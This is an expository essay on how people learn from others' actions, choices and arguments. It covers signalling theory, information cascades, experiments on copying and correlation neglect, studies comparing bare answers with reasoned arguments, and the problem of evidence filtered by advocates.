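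Spence's theory of signalling explains when an action is better evidence than a claim. In his example, less productive workers produce 1 unit of value and more productive workers produce 2, but an employer can't tell them apart. Education doesn't change what anyone produces, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive worker only y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got 1.5 units would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without it. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without it. Only the more productive workers therefore get educated, so the employer can tell the two groups apart.

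The evidence comes from the difference in cost between workers. If education cost everyone y/2, all the workers would get it and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive it was. The requirement also has to be at the right level. If 0.8 units were enough, even the less productive workers would be better off getting the education, with 1.2, so everyone would get it. An expensive action is therefore not always informative. A rich person may give up less by making a large donation than a poor person does by making a small one.

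The anthropologist Joseph Henrich applies a related idea to how people learn beliefs from each other. In his theory, learners look for *credibility-enhancing displays*, actions that a person would be unlikely to take unless they held the belief they profess. Eating a wild mushroom after calling it edible is such a display. It can be persuasive even though it is no sacrifice for a sincere person, because a liar would risk death. Henrich used the theory to help explain why people adopt religions whose followers fast, give away their wealth or accept martyrdom.

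Suppose a man at the footbridge says it is safe and then leads his small children across. He might do this with probability 0.3 if he thinks the bridge is safe and 0.003 if he thinks it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the crossing is strong evidence that he believes what he said. A parent who thought the bridge was unsafe would have hardly any reason to take that risk, and a less risky action would have been less convincing.

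But you want to know whether the bridge is safe. Suppose he has only glanced at it, and people who glance at footbridges think they are safe 95% of the time when they are and 80% of the time when they aren't. Even if you knew he thought the bridge was safe, the likelihood ratio would be only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, which would raise your probability that it is safe from 90% to 91%. Seeing the bridge hold while the family crosses would be much better evidence, but that evidence doesn't depend on his confidence.

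People have died for religions that contradict each other, so some of them must have been sincere and wrong. The California homeowners also backed their opinions with money, and those who bought insurance were more likely to expect serious damage. Yet Palm and Hodgson found no significant link between having insurance and living near an active fault. In the two counties with maps of how hard the ground might shake, they found no link between insurance and expected shaking either. The one clear geographical pattern was in Los Angeles County, where insurance was most common in the San Fernando Valley, the site of an earthquake in 1971.

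## How copied conclusions multiply without adding evidence

One house insured against earthquakes is weak evidence about earthquake risk. A whole street of insured houses is stronger evidence if the owners decided separately. If one owner bought a policy and the rest copied her, all those policies reflect only one decision, and you can't tell this by counting them.

An *information cascade* is a sequence in which people copy earlier choices and disregard their own information, so later choices add no evidence. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person with the only tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can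 infer her tip from her choice. It cancels his own, so he relies on the 51% and also goes to A. He would have gone there whatever his tip, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Nobody in this example reasons badly or cares about fitting in. But if the second person had stubbornly followed his own tip, the third would have known there was one tip for each restaurant. Her own tip was for B, so she would have gone there, and so would everyone after her.

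### How two hikers can decide for a thousand

Suppose a path leads to two footbridges, one to the north and one to the south. Exactly one is sound, and each is equally likely to be. Hikers arrive one at a time. Each looks at the cables and gets a private hint, which points to the sound bridge two times in three, independently of everyone else's. They can see which bridge earlier hikers took, but fog hides what happened to them. This is the basic model from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). The only change is that these hikers follow their own hint when the evidence is evenly balanced, whereas the people in the paper toss a coin.

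A hint for the north bridge has a likelihood ratio of (2/3)/(1/3), or 2. The first hiker has only her own hint, so she follows it. If she goes north, the second hiker infers that her hint favoured north. If his hint also favours north, his odds for north are 4:1 and he goes north. If his favours south, the two hints cancel, so he follows his own and goes south. His choice therefore reveals his hint, as hers did.

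If the first two hikers both went north, the third starts with odds of 4:1 for north. A hint for south halves them to 2:1, so north is still 67% likely to be sound. She therefore goes north whatever her hint. The fourth hiker knows this, so he learns nothing from her choice. He also starts with odds of 4:1 and goes north, as does the thousandth hiker for the same reason.

If the first two hikers choose different bridges, their hints cancel and the third hiker is in the same position as the first. Each pair of hints matches with probability 5/9, so after ten hikers there is a 98% chance that a cascade has begun.

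Each pair of hints has a 4/9 chance of both being right and a 1/9 chance of both being wrong. Otherwise the two hints cancel, and the next pair has the same chances. Right cascades are therefore four times as common as wrong ones, so 20% of cascades lead to the bad bridge, however long the line gets. The paper's coin toss makes the second hiker's choice a less reliable sign of his hint, which raises the share of wrong cascades to 29%.

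If hikers told each other their hints, later hikers would do far better.

| Place in line | Chance of choosing the bad bridge, seeing only earlier choices | Chance of choosing the bad bridge, knowing all earlier hints |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 33% | 33% |
| 3rd | 26% | 26% |
| 5th | 23% | 21% |
| 9th | 21% | 14% |
| 21st | 20% | 6% |
| 101st | 20% | Less than 0.1% |

The information disappears because the hikers can only choose between two bridges. After two hikers have gone north, the third thinks the north bridge is 89% likely to be sound if her hint agrees and 67% likely if it doesn't, so she goes north either way. If she announced her probability, the fourth hiker could work out her hint, and the hikers would keep learning from each other.

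A slightly better-informed person at the front makes things worse. Suppose the first hiker's hints are right 67% of the time, just above two in three. The second hiker now has a reason to prefer her hint to his own, and everyone else copies her too, so the whole line depends on one hint and goes wrong 33% of the time instead of 20%. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the research since 1992, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that the ancient Hebrew high court guarded against this problem by having judges vote in inverse order of seniority. The junior judges had to commit themselves before hearing from those they were most likely to copy.

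The review also describes how cascades can lead to deaths. Patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. A doctor who knows that ten patients have turned down a kidney may think all ten found something wrong with it, when perhaps only the first two or three had reasons of their own.

### One new fact

Even after a thousand people have crossed the north bridge, the next hiker's odds for north are still 4:1. If a ranger then posts one more hint, as reliable as the others, and it favours the south bridge, the odds for north fall to 2:1. A hiker whose own hint also favours south is now at 1:1, so she goes south, and those behind her can learn from her choice.

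If the thousand hikers were wrong, one public hint for the sound bridge gives the line a 53% chance of settling on that bridge. If they were right and the hint is misleading, the line still settles on the sound bridge 93% of the time. Averaged over all cases, including those where the hint confirms what people are already doing, one public hint cuts the share of lines that end up wrong from 20% to about 15%.

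Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of repeated public announcements on a line of 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time. Without announcements, people settle on the right choice 81% of the time. An average of one announcement per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. By contrast, customs that people enforce by punishing those who break them get harder to change as more people join.

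The 1992 paper suggests a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers were deciding whether to plant hybrid corn. The new seed yielded three times as much as the old, and the share of growers planting it rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later it was down to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. A cascade would explain how so many people could change their minds so fast, but so would each household trying the corn and disliking it.

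### How readily people copy in experiments

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. The first urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and the second held the opposite mix, so a single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. Participants didn't know which urn the experimenters were using. They took turns looking at a ball in private and then announcing which urn they thought it came from. They earned money for a correct guess. When the early guesses leaned one way, cascades usually followed, as the theory predicts.

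Later work suggested that people copy less than they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments of this kind and estimated which choice paid best in each situation. When participants would have done better to follow others against their own signal, they failed to do so more often than not. The average participant went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2:1, whereas someone who only wanted to be right would do so at any odds above 1:1. Any worry that earlier participants had made mistakes doesn't explain the gap, because Weizsäcker estimated the odds from people's actual choices, including the mistaken ones.

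When the third hiker in the footbridge example has seen two people go the other way, the odds are exactly 2:1 against her own hint. By Weizsäcker's estimate, a typical participant would be undecided at that point, which is where, in theory, people start to copy.

In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment that the *American Economic Review* published in 2013, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object to how Weizsäcker estimated the payoffs. The experimenters had told participants how reliable the signals were, but Weizsäcker estimated that reliability from the signals that happened to come up, so the estimates could differ a lot from the true figure. In four versions of the experiment, they could even imply that the first person in line, who had only a signal to go on, should do the opposite of what it suggested.

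Ziegelmeyer and colleagues redid the analysis with the true figures, using 30,683 decisions that largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's data.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that their own signal is wrong at which half of participants go against it | 68% | 61% |
| Share who follow others when it pays to | 44% | 60% |

A chance of 61% corresponds to odds of about 1.6:1, so people still trusted their own signals too much, but less than Weizsäcker had thought. They also lost little by this mistake. When following others was the better choice, participants earned 87% of what the best choice would have given them, compared with 93% when following their own signal was better. The bias nearly disappeared in a single large experiment by the same three researchers, also mentioned in the comment, which covered almost 20,000 decisions.

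Later hikers do better if earlier ones rely on their own hints for longer. If the hikers copied only when one bridge had a lead of three, and everyone knew this, 11% of cascades would be wrong instead of 20%. But hikers who saw a lead of two and followed a contrary hint would be wrong two times in three.

### Counting the same evidence again

People also make the opposite mistake of treating repeated information as new. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable estimate. In one round these were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw all four numbers, while the other saw A's estimate of 12 and then the average of 12 with each of the other estimates (10.5, 11 and 6).

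Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that 12 and another number average 10.5 can work out that the other is 9. The best estimate for both was the average of the four original numbers, 7.75. Simply averaging the second group's four messages gives 9.88, because A's estimate is in all of them. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In this round the container held 10 items, so the mistake happened to help, but over the whole experiment the second group earned less.

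The participants knew exactly how the computer had produced the messages and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin. Even so, the two groups' answers differed in the expected direction in nine rounds out of ten. Tripling the pay made people work longer but didn't reduce the error. Most participants corrected for the overlap either almost completely or hardly at all. Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction).

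People don't always make this error. The median was 0 in a simpler version with only two computers and two messages. In another version of the full task, participants saw both kinds of message, which drew their attention to the overlap. The vast majority then gave the right answer, so they could do the arithmetic once they noticed it was needed. People who read several news reports or hear several friends' opinions seldom see so clearly where the information came from.

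In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) worked out what happens when everyone in a long line makes this mistake. Their naive diners assume each earlier diner relied only on a private signal. If 100 people in a row have gone to Restaurant A, a rational diner counts two signals in its favour, but a naive diner counts 100. With the hikers' hints, ten matching choices would make a naive hiker 99.9% confident, when the right figure is 80%.

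Announcing exact probabilities would have kept the rational hikers learning, but it doesn't protect naive people. The second person's probability already includes the first person's signal, so a naive third person who hears both counts that signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, the fifth eight times, and so on. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, the line became fully confident in the wrong answer 11% of the time, in a setting where rational people would always reach the truth eventually. In 2026, Sánchez Peña repaired a gap in one of the paper's proofs, and the proof's conclusion still holds.

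In the model, everyone ignores the overlap, whereas many of Enke and Zimmermann's participants corrected for it. But those participants knew who had copied what. As Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) note, it seems unrealistic to expect people to discount the overlap fully when they see all their neighbours choose the same restaurant, stock or drug.

### Too little weight on one stranger, too much on a crowd

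A person can give too little weight to each stranger and still fail to notice that the strangers copied each other. The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible, even though one suggests that people learn too little from others and the other suggests that they learn too much.

Suppose a hiker counts every earlier choice as half a hint, without asking who copied whom. The hikers ahead of him follow the rules of the original example, and all of them have gone north so far.

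| Hikers who have gone north | Chance that north is sound | Chance according to this hiker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 59% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 97% |
| 20 | 80% | 99.9% |

If his own hint favours south and two hikers ahead of him have taken the north bridge, he is only 50% confident in it, so he ignores them when he should follow. After ten hikers, he is 94% confident in the north bridge when he should be 67% confident. He would therefore look stubborn in an experiment with short lines, but gullible if the lines were long.

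Eyster and Rabin argue that experimenters have focused too much on how people weigh their own signals against everyone else's. They think that whether a long line of people reaches the right answer depends more on how people weigh the earliest signals against later ones. Someone who stubbornly favors their own signal can still become certain of something false if they count the first few signals over and over.

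### Reporting an impression and a view

Banerjee points out that people who don't yet know their places in line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. Suppose the first 21 of 1,000 hikers chose without seeing what the others did. On average seven of them would take the bad bridge, but everyone behind them would have at least 21 hints to use. About 50 hikers in all would take the bad bridge, compared with about 200 in an ordinary line.

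In a conversation, people can get some of the same benefit by giving two numbers, one for their independent impression, formed before deferring to anyone, and one for their all-things-considered view. They can act on the second while others learn from the first.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are forecasting whether a new product will sell, and each starts at 50%. Ana finds evidence that quadruples the odds that it will. Ben hears her view, then finds separate evidence that halves the odds. Chloe hears Ben's view, knows that it includes Ana's, and finds further evidence that doubles the odds.

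| | Independent impression | All-things-considered view |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% |
| Ben | 33% | 67% |
| Chloe | 67% | 80% |

If you hear only the views, all three people seem to favour the product. Treating those views as independent would give odds of 4 × 2 × 4 = 32:1, or 97%. The impressions show that Ben's own evidence counted against it. Combining the three impressions gives 4 × 1/2 × 2 = 4:1, or 80%, which is what the evidence supports. The difference would grow with a longer chain, which might form when people repeat each other's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Impressions can still overlap if two people have read the same report, so it helps if they also mention their main sources.

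One objection is that people can't cleanly separate the two numbers. Once Ben knows that Ana is at 80%, he may look harder for evidence that supports her view and be quicker to explain away evidence against it. He can't subtract her influence afterwards because he doesn't know how large it was. Besides, nearly everything he knows about the market came from other people, and an impression that excluded all of it would be worthless. He has to decide what to exclude. He might accept what others say they have observed and set aside what they conclude from it, but other people may choose differently.

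Even a rough separation is better than none. Suppose Ben and Chloe each mistakenly count half the weight of what they heard as part of their own impressions. Ben would then report 50% instead of 33%, and Chloe 74% instead of 67%. Combining these with Ana's 80% gives 92%, which is too high, but closer to the correct 80% than the 97% you would get from their views. They could avoid most of the problem by writing down their impressions before talking to each other. That is easy for three colleagues assessing a new product, but much harder for someone who has heard other people's opinions on a question for years.

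## Experiments comparing answers alone with answers plus arguments

In theory, a hiker who hears the hints of everyone ahead does far better than one who sees only their choices. Real people might not, since they can ignore good reasons or fall for bad ones. Psychologists have tested this by showing people another person's answer, with or without an argument for it.

People make some use of an answer given without arguments. In a typical advice experiment, you estimate a quantity, see an adviser's estimate and can then revise your own. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way towards the adviser's estimate when they had no sign of the adviser's quality, 32% when the description suggested poor advice and 48% when it suggested good advice. So if you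 guess that a jar holds 200 marbles and an unknown adviser says 300, you would typically move to 237. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* mentions one possible reason why people move so little: they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. If that is right, hearing the adviser's reasons should affect how far they move.

### Two puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Many of the experiments use the same two puzzles. In the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If the ball costs b dollars, then b + (b + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

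In the second, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her, and he is married. Most people say you can't tell, because you don't know whether Linda is married.

Both are *demonstrable* problems, which psychologists also call intellective. This means that someone who has the right answer can prove it to others using only facts and rules the others already accept. On a *judgmental* problem, such as predicting who will win an election, nobody can prove the answer during the conversation.

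### A stranger's printed argument

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014), 42 students in Paris answered the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones. After each answer, the student read a printed argument from an earlier participant and could then change the answer. The argument gave no sign of its writer's confidence or expertise.

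Students with a wrong answer read a correct argument on 40 occasions and switched to the right answer on 18 of them (45%). Students with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one on 35 occasions, and none switched. The second result is not very surprising, because a student who had solved the puzzle probably knew what was wrong with the other answer.

As a harder test, Trouche and colleagues checked whether people who hadn't worked out the puzzle would accept a bad argument. They changed the second puzzle to ask whether a married person is looking at another married person, so that "you can't tell" is the right answer and the old argument for "yes" no longer works. They then showed people the same arguments as before. Only 1 of the 26 people who had said "you can't tell" changed their mind, compared with 21 of the 50 who gave that answer to the original puzzle.

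Those rates, 4% and 42%, give a likelihood ratio of about 11, compared with about 1.2 for the layperson in the earlier invented example. The ratio of 11 is uncertain because so few people took part, but on this puzzle laypeople could tell a good argument from a bad one that used the same words.

Confidence hardly affected who changed their mind. In an online experiment, 166 people gave the usual wrong answer to the original puzzle, and 35% of them said they were as confident in it as in the things they were most confident about. After reading one correct argument, 39% of the 166 switched, and nearly all of those who switched could then explain the right answer. The switching rate was 42% in the more confident half and 36% in the less confident half, a difference that could be due to chance. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument was simple enough to produce a sudden insight before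 people could think of objections.

The researchers had picked the arguments themselves, so they might have chosen unusually good ones. When they repeated the experiment with five correct arguments drawn at random, 49% of people with the wrong answer switched. The least effective argument persuaded 33% and the most effective 63%. But everyone who read an argument also saw the answer it supported, and the answer alone might have made some people check their work.

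### Talking and silently looking

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, gave both puzzles to 226 first-year students in Lyon, in 12 groups of 11 to 25. Everyone first worked alone for a few minutes, writing down an answer five times. Students in six of the groups could then discuss the puzzle with their neighbours, while those in the other six could look at their neighbours' answers but not talk. All 12 groups had to try to reach a consensus.

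In the talking groups, the right answer spread from neighbour to neighbour until everyone accepted it, as long as someone had found it at the start. This happened even in a group where only 2 of 14 students started with the right answer, and in another where 3 of 24 did. In the silent groups, right answers to the bat-and-ball problem increased slowly, and no faster than when students worked alone. On the married-person problem, the silent groups did not improve.

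Discussion was less good at producing a right answer that nobody had at the start. One of the talking groups had no right answers before or after the discussion. Trouche and colleagues had more success with groups of three to five students. Of the 11 groups in which nobody had solved the married-person problem alone, three solved it together.

Seeing other people's answers without discussing them can work better than it did in Lyon. In *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks*, Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues (2014) ran five sessions of 20 people, who answered each of three puzzles, the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones, five times. In one session participants saw nobody else's answers, and in the other four they saw those of some or all of the other participants. Right answers spread in three of those four sessions. Participants earned money for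 every right answer, which may have encouraged them to check a surprising one, and it takes only a few seconds to check that 5 cents solves the bat-and-ball problem.

But seeing the right answers to one puzzle didn't help Rahwan's participants with the next. Trouche and colleagues ran small-group discussions, after which 31 of the 55 people whose groups had reached the right answer could solve two new puzzles by themselves. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Trouche's new puzzles worked the same way as the old one, while Rahwan's had little in common except that the first answer to come to mind was wrong.

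### The same answer with and without a reason

In a discussion, people hear arguments, but they can also hear how sure someone sounds or feel pressure to agree. So in a series of online studies, Claidière and colleagues varied what people saw after answering the married-person problem. The table covers people who first gave the usual wrong answer.

| What they saw | Share who switched to the right answer |
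|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants had given the right answer | 0% |
| An incomplete argument from one participant | 22% |
| The experimenters' word that it was the right answer | 39% |
| A complete argument from one participant | 50% |
| An argument for each answer, with 45 of 50 participants wrong | 47% |
| An argument for each answer, with 45 of 50 participants right | 62% |
| The experimenters' word and a complete argument | 78% |

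Nobody changed their mind because of the majority alone. Participants in the cascade experiments also trusted their own information too much, but not to this extent. Perhaps people who felt sure of their answer assumed the other 45 had fallen for a trick. Once people had read arguments for both answers, the majority's answer made little difference. The gap between 47% and 62% could be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

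The experimenters' word was much more persuasive than the majority's, and adding an argument doubled the share of people who switched, from 39% to 78%. Of these comparisons, this is the closest to advice with and without a justification, because the source and the answer were the same both times. Authority also seems to have made the argument more persuasive, since only 50% switched after reading a complete argument from another participant. Those figures come from separate studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the argument only partly removed the influence of authority, even on a puzzle with a short proof.

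Complete arguments also persuaded more people than incomplete ones (49.6% versus 22.2%). A complete argument went through both possibilities, that Linda is married and that she is not, while an incomplete one might say only that her marital status makes no difference. Incomplete arguments convinced 26 people, 18 of whom then wrote a complete argument of their own, so those 18 must have worked out the missing steps.

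### Passing it on

People who understand an argument can pass it on. Claidière and colleagues showed participants a complete argument for the right answer and asked those it convinced to write their own. The researchers chose one of the complete arguments at random, showed it to new participants, and continued for eight generations. The arguments were about as persuasive at the end as at the start. Participants mostly rebuilt the argument instead of memorising it, and some wrote clearer versions than the ones they had read.

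The researchers left out incomplete and confused arguments at each step, which makes the chains look more reliable than ordinary conversation. They also modelled a population in which 10% of people find the correct argument on their own. If half of the others would accept a correct argument and be able to repeat it, the share who know it settles at about 18% when each person hears one argument from the previous generation, and at about 49% when each person hears three.

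People who accept an answer on authority have more trouble passing it on. Of the 22 people who had accepted the experimenters' word without an argument, only 7 could give a complete argument for the answer. None of them mentioned that the experimenters had told them the answer. When Claidière and colleagues showed some of the resulting bad arguments to 35 people with the wrong answer, only one reached the right answer and explained it correctly.

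Those people may have thought that a logic puzzle called for a logical argument. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (Mercier, Majima and colleagues, 2019) used a task in which it made more sense to cite an expert. About 600 people in the United States and Japan judged which of two squiggly lines was longer, for ten pairs of lines. After each answer, they saw what seemed to be the answer of one earlier participant, or the answers of seven, and then learned which line was longer. In one version, the earlier participant had been right about all nine pairs before the last, which most people misjudged by eye. In another, the majority of the seven had been right about all nine.

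Most people who misjudged the last pair deferred to these proven experts. The exception was the Japanese participants in a third version, where the expert was reliable only when confident. Most of them did not follow the expert's confident answer. The researchers then asked everyone to write an argument to convince the next participant. "The person before me was always right" would have been a good argument, but in nearly every version only a minority mentioned the expert. The highest share was 57%, among Americans who had followed a majority. Some people instead described features of the lines, even though the other line had looked longer to them.

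Even when people do mention the expert, hearing about the expert may persuade others less than watching the expert perform. In a second experiment, about 600 new participants read a message saying that either one person or a majority had been right on all nine earlier pairs. Their odds of switching were 65% lower in the United States and 92% lower in Japan than those of people who had watched this happen. If 80% of people would switch after watching, reductions in odds of that size would mean that 58% and 24%, respectively, would switch after reading the message.

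Some of this drop is reasonable, because someone who only reads about a track record also has to trust the writer. The researchers told readers that the writer would earn a bonus if the readers answered correctly, but readers may not have believed it. Either way, a conclusion that spreads by deference can lose its support after one step. The second person has seen the expert perform, but may give the third only a weak argument that was not their own reason for believing the conclusion.

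### Debates, and numbers without debates

Arguments might also help with questions that a group can't settle by proof. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested this with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. The audience had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

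The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers from those groups. In a later experiment with 100 students, the average of four groups' answers was also more accurate than the average first answer of the whole crowd of 5,180. Averages improved by less than 3% on questions that nobody had discussed, so a second attempt alone didn't explain the improvement.

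The groups were also more accurate than they would have been if they had taken the average or the middle answer, or followed their most confident member. When Navajas and colleagues asked the 100 students how they had reached agreement, the students gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" the highest rating, 7.7 out of 10. This is weaker evidence than the puzzle experiments provide, because people may misremember how they agreed, and the study had no groups that exchanged only numbers. Keeping the groups separate also helped. Answers within each group became more alike, but the groups moved further apart, so one group's mistake could not spread through the whole crowd as it might in a cascade.

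People can also improve without hearing any reasons. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) asked 216 people to estimate quantities such as the population of Tokyo. Participants then saw between 1 and 11 other people's estimates, or the average of those estimates, and answered again. Individuals became substantially more accurate, but the group's median estimate barely improved.

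Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, explain how this can happen with an equation:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance,

where the variance measures how spread out the answers are. If people move closer together, the variance falls, so individuals improve unless the group's average gets worse by more than that.

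Suppose a jar holds 300 marbles and three people guess 200, 400 and 420. Their average is 340, which is off by 40, while their individual guesses are off by 100, 100 and 120. If they see each other's guesses and all settle on 380, the group's average is now off by 80, but each person is closer to the truth than before. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six experiments with 2,236 trials, some with discussion and some with only numbers. Individuals usually became more accurate, often even when their group's average got worse.

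Better answers after a discussion therefore do not show that the arguments helped, since people might have improved as much by exchanging numbers. The results from Buenos Aires are more informative because the groups' averages improved too. But exchanging numbers can also sometimes improve a group's average. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that whether numbers or informal discussion works better depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

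### When nobody can prove the answer

The main limitation of the puzzle experiments is that a layperson can check the answers. Even when an answer can be shown to be right, groups don't always adopt it. Trouche and colleagues gave 10-year-olds three arithmetic problems to discuss in groups. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups that included a child with the right answer adopted it. On the third, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, only 8 of 13 did, and confident children with the wrong answer often convinced the others. Trouche and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which pairs of people solved easy mathematics problems. In 12 pairs the more confident person was wrong, and 7 of those pairs chose the wrong answer.

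Arguments are even less reliable when listeners lack the ideas they need to judge them. In one experiment, researchers gave people arguments for and against the standard answers to base-rate puzzles, which require combining new evidence with how common something is. The arguments for the standard answer were no more convincing than those against it. Trouche and colleagues point out that experts had long argued about some of these puzzles themselves. In another experiment, discussion made children worse at a physics problem that required distinguishing the speed of a point from the speed of rotation. The children with the wrong answer may have had the more sensible arguments, given what they knew.

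With forecasts, even experts can't check the answer until the event happens or the deadline passes. Suppose two specialists disagree about whether a new technology will be widely used within ten years. One cites how fast it has improved, and the other cites how slowly companies adopted earlier inventions. Both points may be true, but a listener can't check how much weight each deserves the way they can check that the ball costs 5 cents.

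You therefore can't assume that the ratio of 11 from the married-person problem applies to a forecast. Navajas and colleagues mention a proposal that groups should share reasons when solving problems but combine numbers when making predictions. But a forecast may rest on a calculation or a historical figure that someone can check. Hearing the argument would let a listener correct a mistake in either, even if the forecast as a whole remained a matter of judgment.

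## When visible reasoning misleads

Good arguments mostly persuaded people in the puzzle experiments, but the puzzles had short proofs and nobody stood to gain from a wrong answer. Many real arguments are hard to check, and the people who make them often care which side you take. Hearing such an argument can leave you worse informed than hearing only a competent person's conclusion.

### Equally convincing histories

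In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a pseudohistory of the ancient world, and thinking it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had fallen for the book. Replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he went back and forth several more times. He stopped only after reading other cranks, who all seemed to have overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted each other. For example, the story of Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the sinking of Atlantis and a shift in the Earth's orbit.

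Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the archaeology professors. If someone now shows him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age went quite differently, he will agree that it makes sense but still refuse to change his mind. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness, after the psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failure.

He argues that this is what Bayes' rule requires. If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to you as true ones, the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is 1. You can estimate your own ratio much as he did. If you read five incompatible theories about the Flood and all five convince you, at least four false theories have convinced you, because at most one is true. If true theories always convince you and false ones do so 90% of the time, the ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A theory you thought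 was 1% likely before reading about it is then about 1.1% likely afterward.

Alexander admits the policy has drawbacks. People who reject every strange argument keep whatever beliefs they grew up with, and in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is a strange claim. He also thinks that only people who never learned this helplessness can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

The policy also makes sense only in fields where you know you judge badly. Laypeople were very good at telling a good argument from a bad one on the married-person problem, where the ratio was about 11. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but he gives it up for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

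### Ten true points

An advocate can also mislead you when you can check every claim, by choosing which claims you hear. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky points out that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker decided which flips to mention. Here is that probability under three possible rules.

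| How the speaker chose what to report | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| Mentions three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Mentions every head | 6% |

In the last row, you can infer that the other seven flips were tails.

The same reasoning applies to an advocate who makes ten good points. Suppose a claim is 50% likely, and each relevant fact independently favours the right side 60% of the time. A fact that supports the claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If you picked ten facts at random and all ten supported the claim, your odds would rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58:1. But an advocate for the claim may search through many more facts and show you only ten that support it.

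| Facts the advocate could choose from | Chance of finding ten if the claim is true | Chance of finding ten if it is false | Your probability after hearing ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.01% | 98% |
| 20 | 87% | 24% | 78% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 82% | 55% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 50% |

With 50 facts to choose from, the advocate could almost certainly have found ten points for either side. Hearing the ten they chose should move you from 50% to about 50.02%, even though all ten are true and relevant.

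Ten points can even count against the claim. If the advocate had 50 facts and would have used every one that helped, then the other 40 must point the other way, and the claim is almost certainly false. Yudkowsky describes this effect in a comment under the essay. Your confidence should rise as the advocate talks, because each new point rules out a smaller total, and then fall sharply at "Therefore", because you now know there are no more.

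The economist Paul Milgrom studied the same problem in a 1981 model in which a seller can hide facts but can't lie. If a car has been through 20 safety checks and the seller says only that it passed at least ten, you should assume it passed exactly ten, because a seller whose car had passed eleven would have said eleven. When buyers reason like this, sellers do best to reveal everything. But this reasoning requires knowing how much the seller could have told you, and you usually don't know how much a stranger making an argument could have told you.

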